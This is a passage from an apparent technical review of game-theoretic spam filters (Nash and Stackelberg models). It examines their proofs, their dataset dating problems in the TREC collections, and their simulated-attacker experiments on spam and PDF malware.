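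The AUC and F-measure results of 2009 and 2011 are measurements of particular filters, so the mistake does not invalidate them. But it removes the guarantee that those Nash filters were the only equilibrium move for their settings, and the case for playing Nash depended partly on that guarantee.

Brückner and colleagues then tested how much the new bound matters in practice. They drew 400 emails from the provider's corpus, started two different algorithms from random points, and measured the distance between the weight vectors they found. They repeated this ten times for each setting, with ρ₊₁ between 1 and 64. When the settings met the bound, the two solutions agreed to within numerical accuracy. They still agreed when ρ₋₁ was a half or a quarter of the required value. At smaller values, some runs did not converge or began to approach different equilibria. The text reports these failures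 at 1/8 and 1/16 of the required value, but the plot's legend gives 1/16 and 1/64, so it is unclear where they start.

The slack plausibly arises because the theorem has to cover every possible pair of moves, while the players' reactions may be much weaker near the equilibrium. The two slopes can add up to nearly 2 only for a legitimate email with a high score, which both players would like to lower. For spam, the sum is always between −1 and 1. Suppose that at the equilibrium half the emails are spam with sums close to 1, and the other half are legitimate emails with a score of −2, for which the sum is 0.24. Near that equilibrium, the reactions contribute about 0.53/n instead of 4/n, and a product ρ₋₁ρ₊₁ of 0.13 would be enough. It is also possible that a second equilibrium existed and that ten pairs of runs did not find it.

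Some of the published results lie well outside the tested region. In the 2012 experiment on how many words the modelled senders change, one plot varies ρ₊₁ from 1 to 100 and holds ρ₋₁ at 1/n, which is 0.0025 for 400 emails. The product is below the bound by a factor of 400 at ρ₊₁ = 1, 50 at ρ₊₁ = 8 and 4 at ρ₊₁ = 100. Only the right-hand end of the plot is in the range where the algorithms always agreed. The general trend, that senders change more words when rewriting is penalised less, probably holds, because it also appears in the Stackelberg model. The exact word counts at low ρ₊₁ may depend on where the algorithm started.

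It is unclear whether the values of ρ₋₁ used in the main comparison met the bound. The researchers drew the bound as a line on the plot of their tuning results but did not list the values they then used. They plotted separate curves for three values. At ρ₊₁ = 8, 0.125 exactly meets the bound, while 0.002 and 0.0001 fall short by factors of about 60 and 1,250. If the chosen values were as low as those two, a rerun with the same emails could produce a noticeably different filter.

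### What outsiders can rerun

Kanzow could find the flaw in the proof because the whole proof was published, but the experiments are harder to check. Brückner and Scheffer offered their preprocessed emails to other researchers on request in 2009, and in 2011 they named the optimisation program they used, Ipopt. However, none of the three papers mentions released code or gives the exact grids or the chosen values of ρ₋₁.

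Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists the code for *Robust Spammer Detection by Nash Reinforcement Learning*, a 2020 conference paper. The name is similar, but running the code would not test the Potsdam results, because it deals with fake reviews and uses a different, minimax game. In later studies of spam, Li and colleagues and Benfield and colleagues also built their own games.

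The data are another obstacle. TREC 2007 is the standard public corpus of the four, but the methods hardly differ on it. The Nash models had their clearest lead on the service provider's mail, which is the hardest for an outsider to obtain. Someone could rebuild something close to the mailing-list corpus, because its messages came from public lists and a known spam trap. A rerun on that corpus would be useful even without a game model. Training an ordinary SVM and a logistic regression on 400 emails takes seconds, and doing so under both tuning criteria would show whether the choice of criterion is enough to reverse their ranking.

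## Whether the modelled attacker matches how email changed

A careful rerun could show which filter does best on later mail without showing why. Equilibrium training prepares a filter for spammers who respond to it, but mail also changes for other reasons, as spammers sell new products, recipients join new mailing lists, and the amount of spam rises and falls. A game-trained filter may cope well with these changes even if no real spammer behaves like the modelled attacker. Its advantage would then come from something simpler, such as smaller weights or a lower threshold, which a provider could get without game training.

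### What the Nash models predict about later spam

In the 2012 experiments of Brückner and colleagues, the data generator in Nash logistic regression added 22.5 words to the average spam email in the service provider's corpus and deleted 31.2. It added only about one word to the average legitimate email and deleted about one. If real email changes as it does in the game, spam should change far more than legitimate mail. The best-response formula also implies that spam should lose words with positive weights and gain words with negative ones, especially those with the largest weights.

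Words disappearing from spam is weak evidence that spammers respond to filters. Spammers might advertise a different product every month and ignore filters entirely. A filter trained in January would give that month's product name one of its largest weights. In February the name would disappear from spam, as the game predicts, even though nobody had reacted to the filter.

Added words are better evidence, because a spammer who switches from watches to pills has no reason to start writing "meeting" or "minutes". But some apparent additions are due to chance. A word that occurs in 1% of spam is missing from a sample of 200 spam emails about 13% of the time. The filter may then treat the word as a sign of legitimate mail, and later spam will seem to have gained it. A researcher can avoid this error by learning the weights from one sample of old mail and measuring the change against another.

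Comparing two providers whose filters give different weights to the same words would be even more convincing. If spammers respond to filters, the spam sent to each provider should shift toward words that its own filter treats as less spam-like, whereas a change in what spammers sell would affect both providers' spam in the same way. This would be hard to test because many spammers send the same campaign to everyone and providers keep their weights secret.

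The amount of spam can change too. Cormack's *TREC 2006 Spam Track Overview* describes two users whose mail served as private test data for the TREC spam-filter trials. One user's spam rose by about 50% between 2003–2004 and the winter of 2005–2006, while their volume of legitimate mail hardly changed. The other user's spam tripled in a year. Such a rise changes the F-measure even if the filter's error rates stay the same. A filter that catches 90% of spam and blocks 5% of legitimate mail has an F-measure of 0.92 on 100 spam and 100 legitimate emails, and 0.94 on 300 spam and 100 legitimate emails.

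### Spam features over ten quarters

In *Leveraging Sociological Models for Predictive Analytics* (2012), Colbaugh, Glass and Bauer looked for a trend in real spam. They gathered about 128,000 emails from 1999 to 2006, partly from the spam trap that also supplied some of Brückner and Scheffer's data, and studied the ten quarters from January 2001 to July 2003. They reduced about 250,000 word features to 20 with singular value decomposition, which replaces the word counts with a few weighted sums that keep as much of the variation as possible. For each quarter, they then averaged each of the 20 features separately over the spam and the legitimate mail.

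They plotted one of the 20 features. Its average for spam moved almost steadily towards its average for legitimate mail, which stayed nearly constant. They report similar results for the other 19 features and for other periods.

This fits the game's prediction that spam changes and legitimate mail does not. But the analysis contains no filter, so it cannot show that spammers were reacting to one. Spam might have become more like legitimate mail only because spammers started writing longer messages, and the plotted feature could easily pick up such a change. If it is the leading feature and the researchers did not subtract the averages first, all its word weights have the same sign, and it mostly measures how much ordinary text a message contains. A stronger analysis would have checked whether the words that filters of the time relied on changed faster than other words.

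Colbaugh and colleagues also trained a filter against an opponent, and its game is simple enough to solve by hand. With the squared-error loss they used, the objective is

minimise over w, and maximise over a: Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·(xᵢ + a))² + β‖w‖³ − α‖a‖³

The opponent picks one vector a and adds it to every email, spam and legitimate alike. Every score therefore changes by the same amount, s = w·a. For a given s, the cheapest a points along w and has length |s|/‖w‖, so the opponent's penalty is α|s|³/‖w‖³. If the learner's errors on the n training emails average zero, the shift adds ns² to the loss. The opponent does best at |s| = 2n‖w‖³/(3α), which raises the objective by

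4n³‖w‖⁶ / (27α²)

This extra loss depends only on the size of the weights, not on any property of spam. The opponent can do more damage when the errors do not average zero, so training also pushes the average error toward zero. The opponent therefore works like a stricter penalty on large weights combined with a correction to the average score.

They trained the filter once, on the 1,000 oldest spam and 1,000 oldest legitimate emails, and tested it on the next 16 quarters. Over those four years it lost almost no accuracy, while a well-tuned naive Bayes filter, a standard type that treats each word as separate evidence, lost a substantial amount. The game-trained filter again kept its accuracy better than an ordinary one, but the researchers did not test the same 20-feature linear filter trained without an opponent. Judging by the algebra, that filter with a heavier weight penalty might have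 done just as well.

### An attacker who writes new emails

The opponent in the 2011 Stackelberg model moves existing emails and is penalised for the distance. In 2024, Benfield and colleagues replaced this opponent with one that writes new spam. Their learner trains on a batch of generated spam and the 2,000 oldest emails, each represented by which of the 1,000 most common words it contains. The opponent chooses how often each word appears in the batch, aiming to make the filter classify the batch as legitimate.

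The generator works one word at a time. For word j it has a threshold bⱼ between 0 and 1, and for each new email it takes a random number z from the same range. If z is greater than bⱼ, the email contains the word. With a threshold of 0.3, about 70% of the generated emails contain it. An exact yes-or-no rule has no useful slope for an optimiser, so the researchers use a smooth curve instead:

t = ½(tanh(α(z − bⱼ)) + 1)

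The steepness α starts at 1,000, which makes the curve almost a step. A draw only 0.01 above the threshold gives a value of 1 to seven decimal places.

This attacker differs from a real spammer in two ways. First, it picks words independently, so they no longer form messages. If half of the old spam advertises "cheap pills" and the other half "low mortgage" rates, it can produce emails about "cheap mortgage" or about nothing in particular. Second, it is not penalised for unrealistic text. Nobody would send its ideal email against a linear filter, which contains every word with a negative weight and none with a positive weight.

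In practice the solver probably never gets that far. It searches for a point where the slopes of both players' costs are zero, and this curve is nearly flat except close to the threshold. Its slope is 500 at the threshold but only about 0.000004 at a distance of 0.01. The solver can therefore stop close to where it began, which may be why the researchers found the results "highly sensitive" to the starting thresholds.

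They found that the most reliable starting point imitated the word frequencies in a random sample of the training data. As printed, their rule sets each word's threshold to the share of emails that contain it. But a word with a threshold of 0.02 appears in 98% of the generated emails, so a rare word would start out very common. This is probably a mistake in the text, since the starting point is meant to resemble the sample. If the solver does stay near this starting point, the learner is mostly training on scrambled copies of old emails, and the game adds little.

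The researchers measure success with the P4 score. If TP and TN count the spam and legitimate emails that the filter classifies correctly, and FP and FN count the legitimate emails it blocks and the spam it misses, then

P4 = 4·TP·TN / (4·TP·TN + (TP + TN)(FP + FN))

A filter that flags every email has no true negatives, so its P4 is 0, but its F-measure can exceed 0.8 when most of the mail is spam. For a filter that catches 80 of 100 spam emails and blocks 10 of 50 legitimate ones, the F-measure is 0.84 and P4 is 0.78. P4 still depends on the threshold, so a better score may come from a better-placed threshold without any improvement in how the filter ranks emails.

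On the TREC mail, the new filter beat logistic regression only in the years after 2001. The researchers tried seven amounts of generated spam, from 5% to 25% of the number of real spam emails in the training set. The smallest amounts, 5% and 7.5%, did best, and 25% did worst in every year except 2003. The researchers conclude that too much generated spam no longer reflects reality.

They also compared their filter with the 2011 Stackelberg model. On the TREC mail, their filter did better in every year from 2003 "for at least one value" of the share. The second data set contained about 3.2 million genuine and fake Amazon reviews of phones and accessories from 1998 to 2014. On these reviews, the 2011 model did better at every share from 2004 to 2006. Their filter did at least as well for at least one share from 2007, and did better at every share from 2012 to 2014.

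### Choosing settings by their test results

Doing better "for at least one value" is a weak result. If the two models were equally good and chance alone decided which came out ahead at each of the seven shares, the new model would win at one or more shares 127 times out of 128. It would do so in all five years from 2003 to 2007 about 96% of the time. The true figures are lower because the seven filters have training emails in common, so their results are correlated. But such a run of wins is still easy to get without any real advantage.

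Picking the best result also inflates the gain. If equally good filters vary with a standard deviation of 0.01 in P4, the best of seven independent ones will on average look about 0.014 better than it is. Trying several starting points for each share increases this effect.

Benfield and colleagues compared both the shares and the starting points on the test years. They describe no separate validation mail and do not say how they chose the penalty on large weights. Some of their results depend less on the choice of share. Small shares did best on both data sets, and the new model beat the 2011 model on the reviews of 2012 to 2014 at all seven shares, though the starting point could still have favoured the new model there.

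A fair procedure would choose the share and the starting point on mail from the first year or two after training, and test on the rest. It would probably choose the smallest share available, or no generated spam at all, because the new filter was no better than logistic regression in those years, and often worse. Brückner and colleagues had the same problem in 2012, when mail from shortly after the training period gave them almost no information about the attacker-cost parameter.

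### Keeping the attacker close to real emails

In 2025, Benfield and colleagues changed the modelled attacker so that it alters real emails and must keep them similar to the originals. They use BERT, a language model that gives texts with similar meanings similar numbers, to convert each message into a list of 512 numbers. The cosine similarity between the lists for the original and altered messages must stay above a limit. This measure is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, and it equals 1 when they point in the same direction.

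Their example is the message "Your account has been compromised! Click here to recover it". Rewording it as "Your account is in danger! Click here to fix it." gets it past a small test filter, and the two versions have a similarity of 0.992. A string of random letters would give the opponent a lower loss, 0.443 compared with 0.869 for the reworded message. But its similarity to the original is only 0.735, so a minimum similarity of 0.9 rules it out.

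This is closer to what a spammer does, but the limit restricts less than it appears to. Similarity depends on the angle between two lists and not on the size of their numbers, so the opponent can multiply all 512 numbers by ten and keep a similarity of 1. If any permitted direction gives a negative score, the opponent can make the score arbitrarily low by moving further in that direction. The resulting list need not correspond to any text. The 2011 model also allows impossible emails, but its squared-distance penalty rules out such extreme moves.

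The opponent could alter 1, 2, 5 or 10 emails, and the limit was set at 0.9, 0.99 or 0.999. In every test year, the best of these 12 combinations for that year beat logistic regression. All 12 filters started training from the weights of that same logistic regression, so they were variations on the baseline, and the best of 12 variations will usually beat the original by chance alone.

Without this selection, the median filter from 100 random starting points stayed close to logistic regression. The largest distance between their yearly P4 scores on the TREC mail was 0.0214, when the opponent could change 10 emails. This distance is the square root of the summed squared differences over eight test years, so the typical difference was about 0.008 a year, and it doesn't indicate which filter scored higher. Letting the opponent change 10 emails gave the best results in 2001 and 2006, but worse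 results than letting it change fewer in 2002 and 2003. The loosest similarity limit, 0.9, consistently had the lowest median.

The restricted model's scores varied considerably less across 100 starting points than the 2024 model's, so a designer would need fewer attempts to find a good filter. The 2011 Stackelberg model did worse than both newer models on the TREC mail in every year except 2006, and it struggled to beat logistic regression on the reviews. The researchers suggest that its distance penalty does not suit the numbers BERT produces. They deposited the paper in their university's repository in March 2026. It is still in its first version, and they chose the settings by test year.

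### When the spammers sent the TREC spam

A yearly test can show how spam changed only if the spam dates from those years. In 2009, Brückner and Scheffer rejected the standard TREC collections because the organisers had fabricated the delivery dates of the spam. The organisers' descriptions show which collections have fabricated dates.

The organisers wanted public test data, but people rarely publish their private mail. They therefore combined legitimate mail from one source with spam from another and hid the signs that the two had different origins. Virus Bulletin's *The TREC 2005 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (2006) describes how they altered recent spam to look as if it had arrived on the same servers and in the same period as the Enron mail. For the 2006 English collection, according to Cormack, they paired each spam message from May 2006 with an older legitimate message and rewrote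 the spam's header to show the same recipient, server and time frame. They also changed names and addresses in the text and removed telltale errors such as incorrect daylight saving time.

By contrast, the 2007 collection contains every message delivered to one server between 8 April and 6 July 2007, according to Cormack and Lynam's *TREC 2007 Public Corpus*.

| TREC collection | Legitimate mail | Spam | Spam dates |
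|---|---|---|---|
| 2005, English | Enron mail | recent spam from a public archive | changed to match the Enron mail |
| 2006, English | messages from the web | almost all from May 2006 | changed to match the legitimate mail |
| 2006, Chinese | a mailing list | a spam trap in the same internet domain | changed to match the legitimate mail |
| 2007, English | all mail to one server | all mail to one server | real |

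The number of re-dated messages in the 2006 English collection is uncertain. Cormack writes that the organisers added about 38,000 spam messages, but the collection has only 37,822 emails, 24,912 of them spam. Virus Bulletin's *The TREC 2006 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (2007) gives the number as about 22,000. The organisers found roughly 1,000 spam messages among the 14,000 they took from the web, and these kept their own dates. Subtracting them from the 24,912 leaves nearly 24,000 re-dated messages. By either estimate, about nine tenths or more of the spam comes from a single month.

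The false dates did little harm to the trials, which compared how well filters learn from a stream of messages. Virus Bulletin's 2006 account reports no sign in the results that any filter detected the forgery. But the dates undermine any conclusion about how spam changed between years. In the 2006 English collection, a message dated 1999 and one dated 2005 may come from the same week of May 2006. The oldest 2,000 emails, on which Benfield and colleagues trained, would then contain the same kind of spam as the later years used for testing.

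The researchers attribute the decline of logistic regression on the TREC mail to spammers who changed their methods. Because the spam was re-dated, that explanation is very unlikely for the years before 2007. The legitimate messages do come from different years, so changes in their topics and senders are a more plausible cause, along with changes in the proportion of spam. The game-trained filter's later gains therefore cannot show that it anticipated spammers. The researchers suggested that this filter did poorly in the early years because the generated spam did not resemble the mail of that period, but those results need another explanation too. Only a test on 2007 mail would involve spam written after the training spam, and that mail went to a different server, so the recipients change along with the date.

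There is some doubt about which emails they used. In 2024 they cited the 2006 and 2007 TREC collections, whose English parts contain 113,241 emails, but they counted only 68,338. In 2025 they gave the same count but cited only the 2006 collection. They also stated that spam makes up 20.7% to 39.4% of each test year. That would require more than 40,000 legitimate test emails, but the two English collections contain only 38,130. The range fits the share of legitimate mail, which is about a third, so they may have swapped the two classes in their description. If the swap is in the data itself, their attacker was rewriting legitimate mail. Whichever collections they used, public English TREC spam has reliable dates only for 2007.

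The Amazon reviews do not have the problem of re-dated spam, but logistic regression declined less on them than on the TREC mail in the 2024 tests. Benfield and colleagues found no general decline in 2025 and suggest that the writers of fake reviews adapted less than spammers did. This makes the reviews a poor test of the benefits of anticipating an attacker.

The email dates in the Potsdam experiments are more reliable. Their long email corpora did not rely on the re-dated TREC spam, and the 2007 TREC collection they used has real dates. That collection covers only three months, which is consistent with the near-tie between methods on it.

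### Tests across different collections

Other recent work trains a filter on one collection and tests it on others. *A Single-Loop Gradient Algorithm for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization via Smooth Approximation* (Cao, Zeng and Zhang, 2025) presents a faster way to solve Stackelberg games in which the opponent may have several equally good responses. The paper applies the method to a spam filter based on the 2011 model, using the English TREC collections of 2006 and 2007, a collection built on Enron mail, and LingSpam, whose legitimate messages come from a linguistics mailing list. The table gives the average accuracy on all four collections, including the one used for training.

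| Trained on | Game, hinge loss | Game, logistic loss | Ordinary SVM | Ordinary logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC 2006 | 85.5% | 83.1% | 81.0% | 73.6% |
| TREC 2007 | 67.5% | 75.7% | 57.7% | 57.6% |
| Enron | 75.9% | 77.4% | 72.3% | 71.3% |
| LingSpam | 75.0% | 72.9% | 57.1% | 52.8% |

The game models did better than the ordinary ones in every row. A slower, general-purpose method for solving the game came within two percentage points of the new algorithm in six of the eight comparisons, so the advantage over ordinary training does not depend much on that algorithm.

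However, Cao and colleagues do not describe any ordering by date, and most of the differences between the collections come from who sent and received the mail. Their modelled opponent also differs from a spammer in that they penalise only changes along the 100 main directions in which the emails vary, which they assume carry the core content. Because the vocabulary has 9,000 terms, most kinds of change incur no penalty.

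The ordinary filters' errors suggest a misplaced threshold. The ordinary SVM trained on TREC 2007 classified 65.4% of the TREC 2006 emails and 16.6% of the LingSpam emails correctly. Spam makes up 65.9% of TREC 2006 and 16.6% of LingSpam, so the filter must have flagged almost everything as spam. The researchers ran the ordinary filters on a standard software library's default settings but chose step sizes for the game models separately for each training collection. The library's filters also learn a fixed offset that they add to every score, and the game models, as written, have none. An offset learned on TREC 2007, where two thirds of the mail is spam, could push unfamiliar legitimate mail over the threshold. Retuning the offset on a few emails from the new source might remove much of the gap with the game models.

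Some of the tests do train filters on older email and test them on newer email. LingSpam dates from 2000, and the two TREC collections date from 2006 and 2007. When trained on LingSpam, the game models classified 63% to 72% of the TREC emails correctly, while the ordinary filters classified only 34% to 39% correctly. This gap too may come from the threshold. Five sixths of LingSpam is legitimate mail, and the ordinary filters let almost all the TREC spam through. A filter that flagged every email would have been right about two thirds of the time on TREC, close to what the game models achieved. When trained on the Enron collection, from 2006, and tested on TREC 2007, the game models led by about three to four percentage points.

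Ordinary filters did better than the game models when trained on TREC 2006 and tested on TREC 2007. The spam in TREC 2006 comes almost entirely from May 2006, and TREC 2007 begins eleven months later. The ordinary SVM reached 89.3% accuracy, compared with 87.3% for the game model with hinge loss. Logistic regression reached 88.5%, compared with 79.5% for the game model with logistic loss. In all of these forward tests, the training and test emails went to different recipients, so none of the tests isolates the effect of newer spam.

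## What happens when attackers do not play the modelled response

Real mail from later years reflects spammers' reactions along with every other change in email. In a simulation, the researcher controls how spammers behave, so they can measure how much a Nash filter gains when spammers make the modelled changes and how much it loses when they don't.

### Four pairings of filter and mail

Brückner and colleagues tested this in 2012, since nobody can be sure that real spammers play a Nash equilibrium. They trained an ordinary filter and a Nash filter on the same 200 spam and 200 legitimate emails, drawn from the oldest mail in a corpus. They then computed the data generator's equilibrium changes to another 400 emails from the same period, and had both filters classify the original and changed versions. They repeated this 100 times on each corpus and averaged the F-measures.

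| Corpus and type of filter | Ordinary filter, unchanged mail | Nash filter, unchanged mail | Ordinary filter, changed mail | Nash filter, changed mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service provider, logistic regression | 0.957 | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.925 |
| Service provider, SVM | 0.955 | 0.939 | 0.928 | 0.939 |
| Mailing lists, logistic regression | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.958 | 0.976 |
| Mailing lists, SVM | 0.987 | 0.985 | 0.961 | 0.976 |
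| Private mail, logistic regression | 0.961 | 0.944 | 0.903 | 0.912 |
| Private mail, SVM | 0.961 | 0.957 | 0.932 | 0.936 |
| TREC 2007, logistic regression | 0.980 | 0.979 | 0.955 | 0.961 |
| TREC 2007, SVM | 0.979 | 0.981 | 0.960 | 0.968 |

On unchanged mail, the ordinary filter does better in seven of the eight rows, all except the Nash SVM on TREC 2007. On changed mail, the Nash filter does better in all eight. On the provider's corpus, Nash logistic regression scores almost the same whether or not the spammers attack, but it does 0.033 worse than the ordinary filter when they don't and only 0.013 better when they do.

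The attack in this test is the one the Nash filter was trained to expect, so the gains on changed mail are close to the best a Nash filter could achieve against these spammers. The test is also easier on the ordinary filter than a targeted attack would be, because the data generator computes its changes against the weights of a Nash filter. A spammer who sent trial messages to the ordinary filter could target that filter's weights instead and would probably lower its score further.

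### How likely the attack must be

Suppose the spammers make the equilibrium changes with probability p and otherwise change nothing. Let a be the ordinary filter's lead on unchanged mail and b the Nash filter's lead on changed mail. The Nash filter has the higher expected F-measure when pb is larger than (1 − p)a, which means

p > a / (a + b)

For logistic regression on the provider's mail, this gives 0.033 / (0.033 + 0.013), or about 72%. The next table shows this break-even probability for every row, along with the number of words the modelled spammers added to or deleted from the average spam email, which the researchers counted in a separate run.

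| Corpus and Nash model | Words changed per spam email | Lost on unchanged mail | Gained on changed mail | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service provider, Nash logistic regression | 53.7 | 0.033 | 0.013 | 72% |
| Service provider, Nash SVM | 41.7 | 0.016 | 0.011 | 59% |
| Private mail, Nash logistic regression | 35.5 | 0.017 | 0.009 | 65% |
| Private mail, Nash SVM | 22.9 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 50% |
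| TREC 2007, Nash logistic regression | 26.4 | 0.001 | 0.006 | 14% |
| TREC 2007, Nash SVM | 19.5 | none | 0.008 | 0% |
| Mailing lists, Nash logistic regression | 19.5 | 0.003 | 0.018 | 14% |
| Mailing lists, Nash SVM | 15.3 | 0.002 | 0.015 | 12% |

The low break-even percentages are rough because the published scores have only three decimals. Before rounding, the loss of 0.001 on TREC 2007 could be anything from 0 to 0.002, so the break-even point could be anywhere from 0% to 29%. Rounding matters less for the provider's 72%, which could be between about 70% and 74%.

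The loss on unchanged mail grows with the amount of rewriting the game predicts. A filter trained against spammers who change 50 words per email cannot rely on the words they are predicted to remove, so it performs worse when those words are still there. On every corpus, the Nash SVM's modelled spammers change fewer words than those in Nash logistic regression, and the Nash SVM has a lower break-even probability.

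The same formula roughly works if p is the share of time the mail is under attack. Suppose that after each update spam stays the same for three weeks and then changes as modelled for one week. On the provider's corpus, ordinary logistic regression would average 0.946 over the four weeks and the Nash version 0.924. On the mailing lists, the Nash version would be slightly ahead, at 0.982 compared with 0.980.

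These figures seem to conflict with the results on real later mail, where the Nash models beat ordinary filters in most comparisons. Their lead was clearest on the provider's mail, where the break-even probability is highest. The likely reason is that real mail changed far more in three years than the modelled attack changes it. Ordinary logistic regression scored an F-measure of 0.957 on unchanged mail and 0.912 under the modelled attack. The plot of F-measures on the provider's later mail covers the range from 0.76 to 0.94, so even its upper end is below the first score, and its lower end is far below the second. The F-measures were this low even though the later mail contains a larger share of spam than the simulated test, which by itself would have raised them.

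So the Nash filter seems to do better than the ordinary filter when mail has changed a lot since training, whatever the cause, and worse when it has not changed. A filter that is a few days old receives mail much like its training mail, and in that case the ordinary filter leads by 0.033 on the provider's corpus. Which filter performs better for a provider therefore depends a good deal on how long it keeps a filter in service.

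### An attacker who knows the filter

In the four-pairing test, spammers either make the modelled changes or do nothing. In *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning*, Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues (2016) tested an attacker who does something else. This attacker knows the filter's weights exactly and wants the lowest possible score, but can change only a limited number of words in each email.

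The test procedure comes from *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2014). The attacker can insert "good words" typical of legitimate mail and obfuscate "bad words" typical of spam, up to a maximum number per email, but cannot change legitimate mail. The researcher can simulate these changes without rewriting any text, because inserting a word changes a 0 to a 1 in the email's vector and obfuscating one changes a 1 to a 0.

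The best attack on a linear filter is to delete words with positive weights and add missing words with negative weights, starting with the largest weights in absolute value and stopping at the limit on changes. Suppose a spam email scores 2 and contains "pills" (weight 1.4) but not "minutes" (weight −1.3). Deleting "pills" lowers the score to 0.6, and adding "minutes" lowers it to −0.7, so two changes are enough to get it past the filter.

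This attacker differs from the data generator in a prediction game in two ways. It incurs no penalty for changes within the limit, and it changes whole words, whereas the data generator's best response shifts every word's value slightly, in proportion to the word's weight. The opponent that Invar-SVM trains against is similar in the first way, since it can delete up to K words without penalty.

Rota Bulò and colleagues compared four linear classifiers: an ordinary SVM, Invar-SVM, the Nash SVM of 2012, and their own Nash SVM, in which both players randomise. The learner chooses an average and a spread for each word weight, the data generator chooses an average and a spread for each changed email, and each minimises its average loss. The researchers randomised both players because spammers and malware authors already use random text and code to hide their work, and because a learner that randomises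 is harder for an attacker to target. They also hoped this learner would depend less on exact assumptions about the attacker. They did not include a Stackelberg model, although the Stackelberg game assumes that the attacker has seen the filter, as the attacker here has.

They measured the share of attacks that each classifier detects when it wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate items. Like the AUC, this measure does not depend on the threshold, so it removes any advantage a game model gets from a lower threshold.

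The researchers repeated the measurement while raising the number of changes the attacker could make. This gives a curve that falls from the detection rate with no attack, and the area under it reflects average detection over all attack strengths. For every method, including the ordinary SVM, they chose the settings with the largest area on a validation set. The comparison is fair in that each method had the same opportunity to prepare. But each was tuned against the attack it would face in the test, which a real provider would not know in advance.

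### Results on spam and PDF malware

For the spam test, Rota Bulò and colleagues used the TREC 2007 corpus and a vocabulary of the 1,000 words that best separated spam from legitimate mail. They drew 1,000 training and 1,000 validation emails from the first 5,000 in the corpus and about 2,000 test emails from the next 5,000, and averaged the results over five repetitions.

Without an attack, all four classifiers detected nearly all the spam. As the number of changes rose, Invar-SVM and the randomised Nash SVM held up better than the ordinary SVM. The plain Nash SVM did not, which surprised the researchers.

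The malware test used 5,993 malicious PDF files from a public collection called Contagio and 5,951 harmless ones from the web. A PDF can contain scripts, Flash objects and executable programs, and keywords in the file mark the type of content in each part. The classifiers' only input was which of 114 such keywords a file contained. The researchers took these keywords from the 1,000 oldest samples and split the data the same way as the email.

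In the PDF malware experiment, the attacker could add keywords but not remove any. Removing an object from a malicious PDF may break the attack it carries, while adding one is easy because the format allows a file to be extended with new versions of its content. The classifiers ranked much as they did for spam, with a clearer trade-off between robustness and detection. Invar-SVM and the randomised Nash SVM were significantly more robust under attack than the other two, but slightly worse at detecting unaltered malware.

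Invar-SVM's protection against added keywords is a little unexpected, because its modelled opponent cannot add anything that a file lacks. One possible reason is that, in the original formulation, the opponent also deletes the most innocent-looking words from legitimate items. A learner trained against such deletions cannot put much weight on any single sign that an item is legitimate, so an attacker gains less by adding one.

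The plain Nash SVM did better when Rota Bulò and colleagues trained the four methods to tell handwritten digits apart, treating one digit in each pair as the attacker. It beat the ordinary SVM on both pairs. It did about as well as the randomised version at telling 1 from 3, but was less robust than Invar-SVM at telling 6 from 7.

If the TREC 2007 mail arrived at an even rate, 5,000 emails took about six days to arrive, and all the training and test mail in the spam experiment falls within less than two weeks. The test therefore shows how the filters respond to one simulated attack on almost current spam, but not how they perform on spam from later years, where the Nash SVM had its wins in 2012. Both results can hold, because a filter can cope well with three years of drift and still be easy to evade for someone who knows its weights.

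### Why evenly spread weights helped

Rota Bulò and colleagues attribute the result to how evenly each classifier spread its weight over the words. Invar-SVM and the randomised Nash SVM spread theirs more evenly than the ordinary and plain Nash SVMs did, so an attacker had to change more words to lower the score by the same amount. If no weight in the earlier example were larger than 0.2, an email that scores 2 would need at least ten changes instead of two.

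The way the Nash game models attacks may explain why it did not produce such weights. The modelled attacker's best response moves an email along w, and how far the score falls depends on the email's score and on ‖w‖², but not on how the weight is divided among words. A filter with one spam word of weight 2 and a filter with four spam words of weight 1 each both have ‖w‖² = 4. In the earlier linear-loss example with ρ₊₁ = 8, the modelled attacker lowers every score by 0.5 under either filter, and the learner's penalty on large weights is also the same. An attacker who can delete one whole word lowers the score by 2 under the first filter but by only 1 under the second. The game therefore gives the learner no reason to prefer the second filter, although it is much harder to evade by deleting words.

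It is less clear why the randomised version did better, since it uses the same squared-distance penalty. The randomness probably contributed little. Each player's cost is convex in its own move, so randomising never brings its average cost below the cost of the average move. Each player should therefore settle on the smallest spread the designer allows, which in these experiments was a variance of 0.000001 for each word weight and 0.001 for each word in an email. With ‖w‖² = 4 and 1,000 words, the two together shift a score by about 0.07 on average, which is small next to the SVM's margin of 1.

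The cap on word weights may matter more. To guarantee that an equilibrium exists, Rota Bulò and colleagues kept the average of every word weight between −W and W, tuning W over 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 1. With a cap of 0.05, a filter must use at least 20 words to reach a score of 1. They list no such cap among the settings of the plain Nash SVM. Dekel and colleagues had used one without any randomising opponent. Testing an ordinary SVM with the same cap would show whether the cap explains the difference, but the four methods did not include one. Rota Bulò and colleagues leave open how the robustness relates to the use of probability distributions.

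They also question the condition that guarantees a unique Nash equilibrium, because they think the larger penalties it requires can make a filter easier to evade. They argue that a weak modelled attacker lets the learner keep a loose boundary around legitimate mail, and that a heavily penalised learner cannot draw a tight one.

### Attackers who substitute words

A limit on the number of changed words still treats every word as separate, but spammers can often replace a telltale word with another that serves the same purpose. In *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (2014), Li and Vorobeychik studied attackers who write "cash" for "money", swap two letters, or put a zero in place of an "o". The usual cost function counts every difference between the old and new email, so replacing "money" with "cash" counts as two changes, one deletion and one addition. Li and Vorobeychik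 group interchangeable words into classes and assign no cost to swaps within a class. On Enron mail, this greatly lowered the cost of evading a filter, and larger classes lowered it more.

Their attacker also decides differently from the data generator in the 2011 and 2012 games. That data generator rewrites blocked emails even when they stay blocked, as in the earlier example where a score of 2.3 falls to 1.8. Li and Vorobeychik's attacker uses a limited number of trial messages to look for the version that gets through with the least change to the original email. If that version would need more change than the attacker allows, the attacker sends the original.

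They tested several learners against this attacker on Enron mail, the LingSpam collection and a set of internet advertisements. The learners included an ordinary SVM and the 2011 Stackelberg models with linear and logistic loss, but no Nash model. One of their own learners, which solves a Stackelberg game against this same attacker, did best on all three data sets, and they describe its advantage as dramatic.

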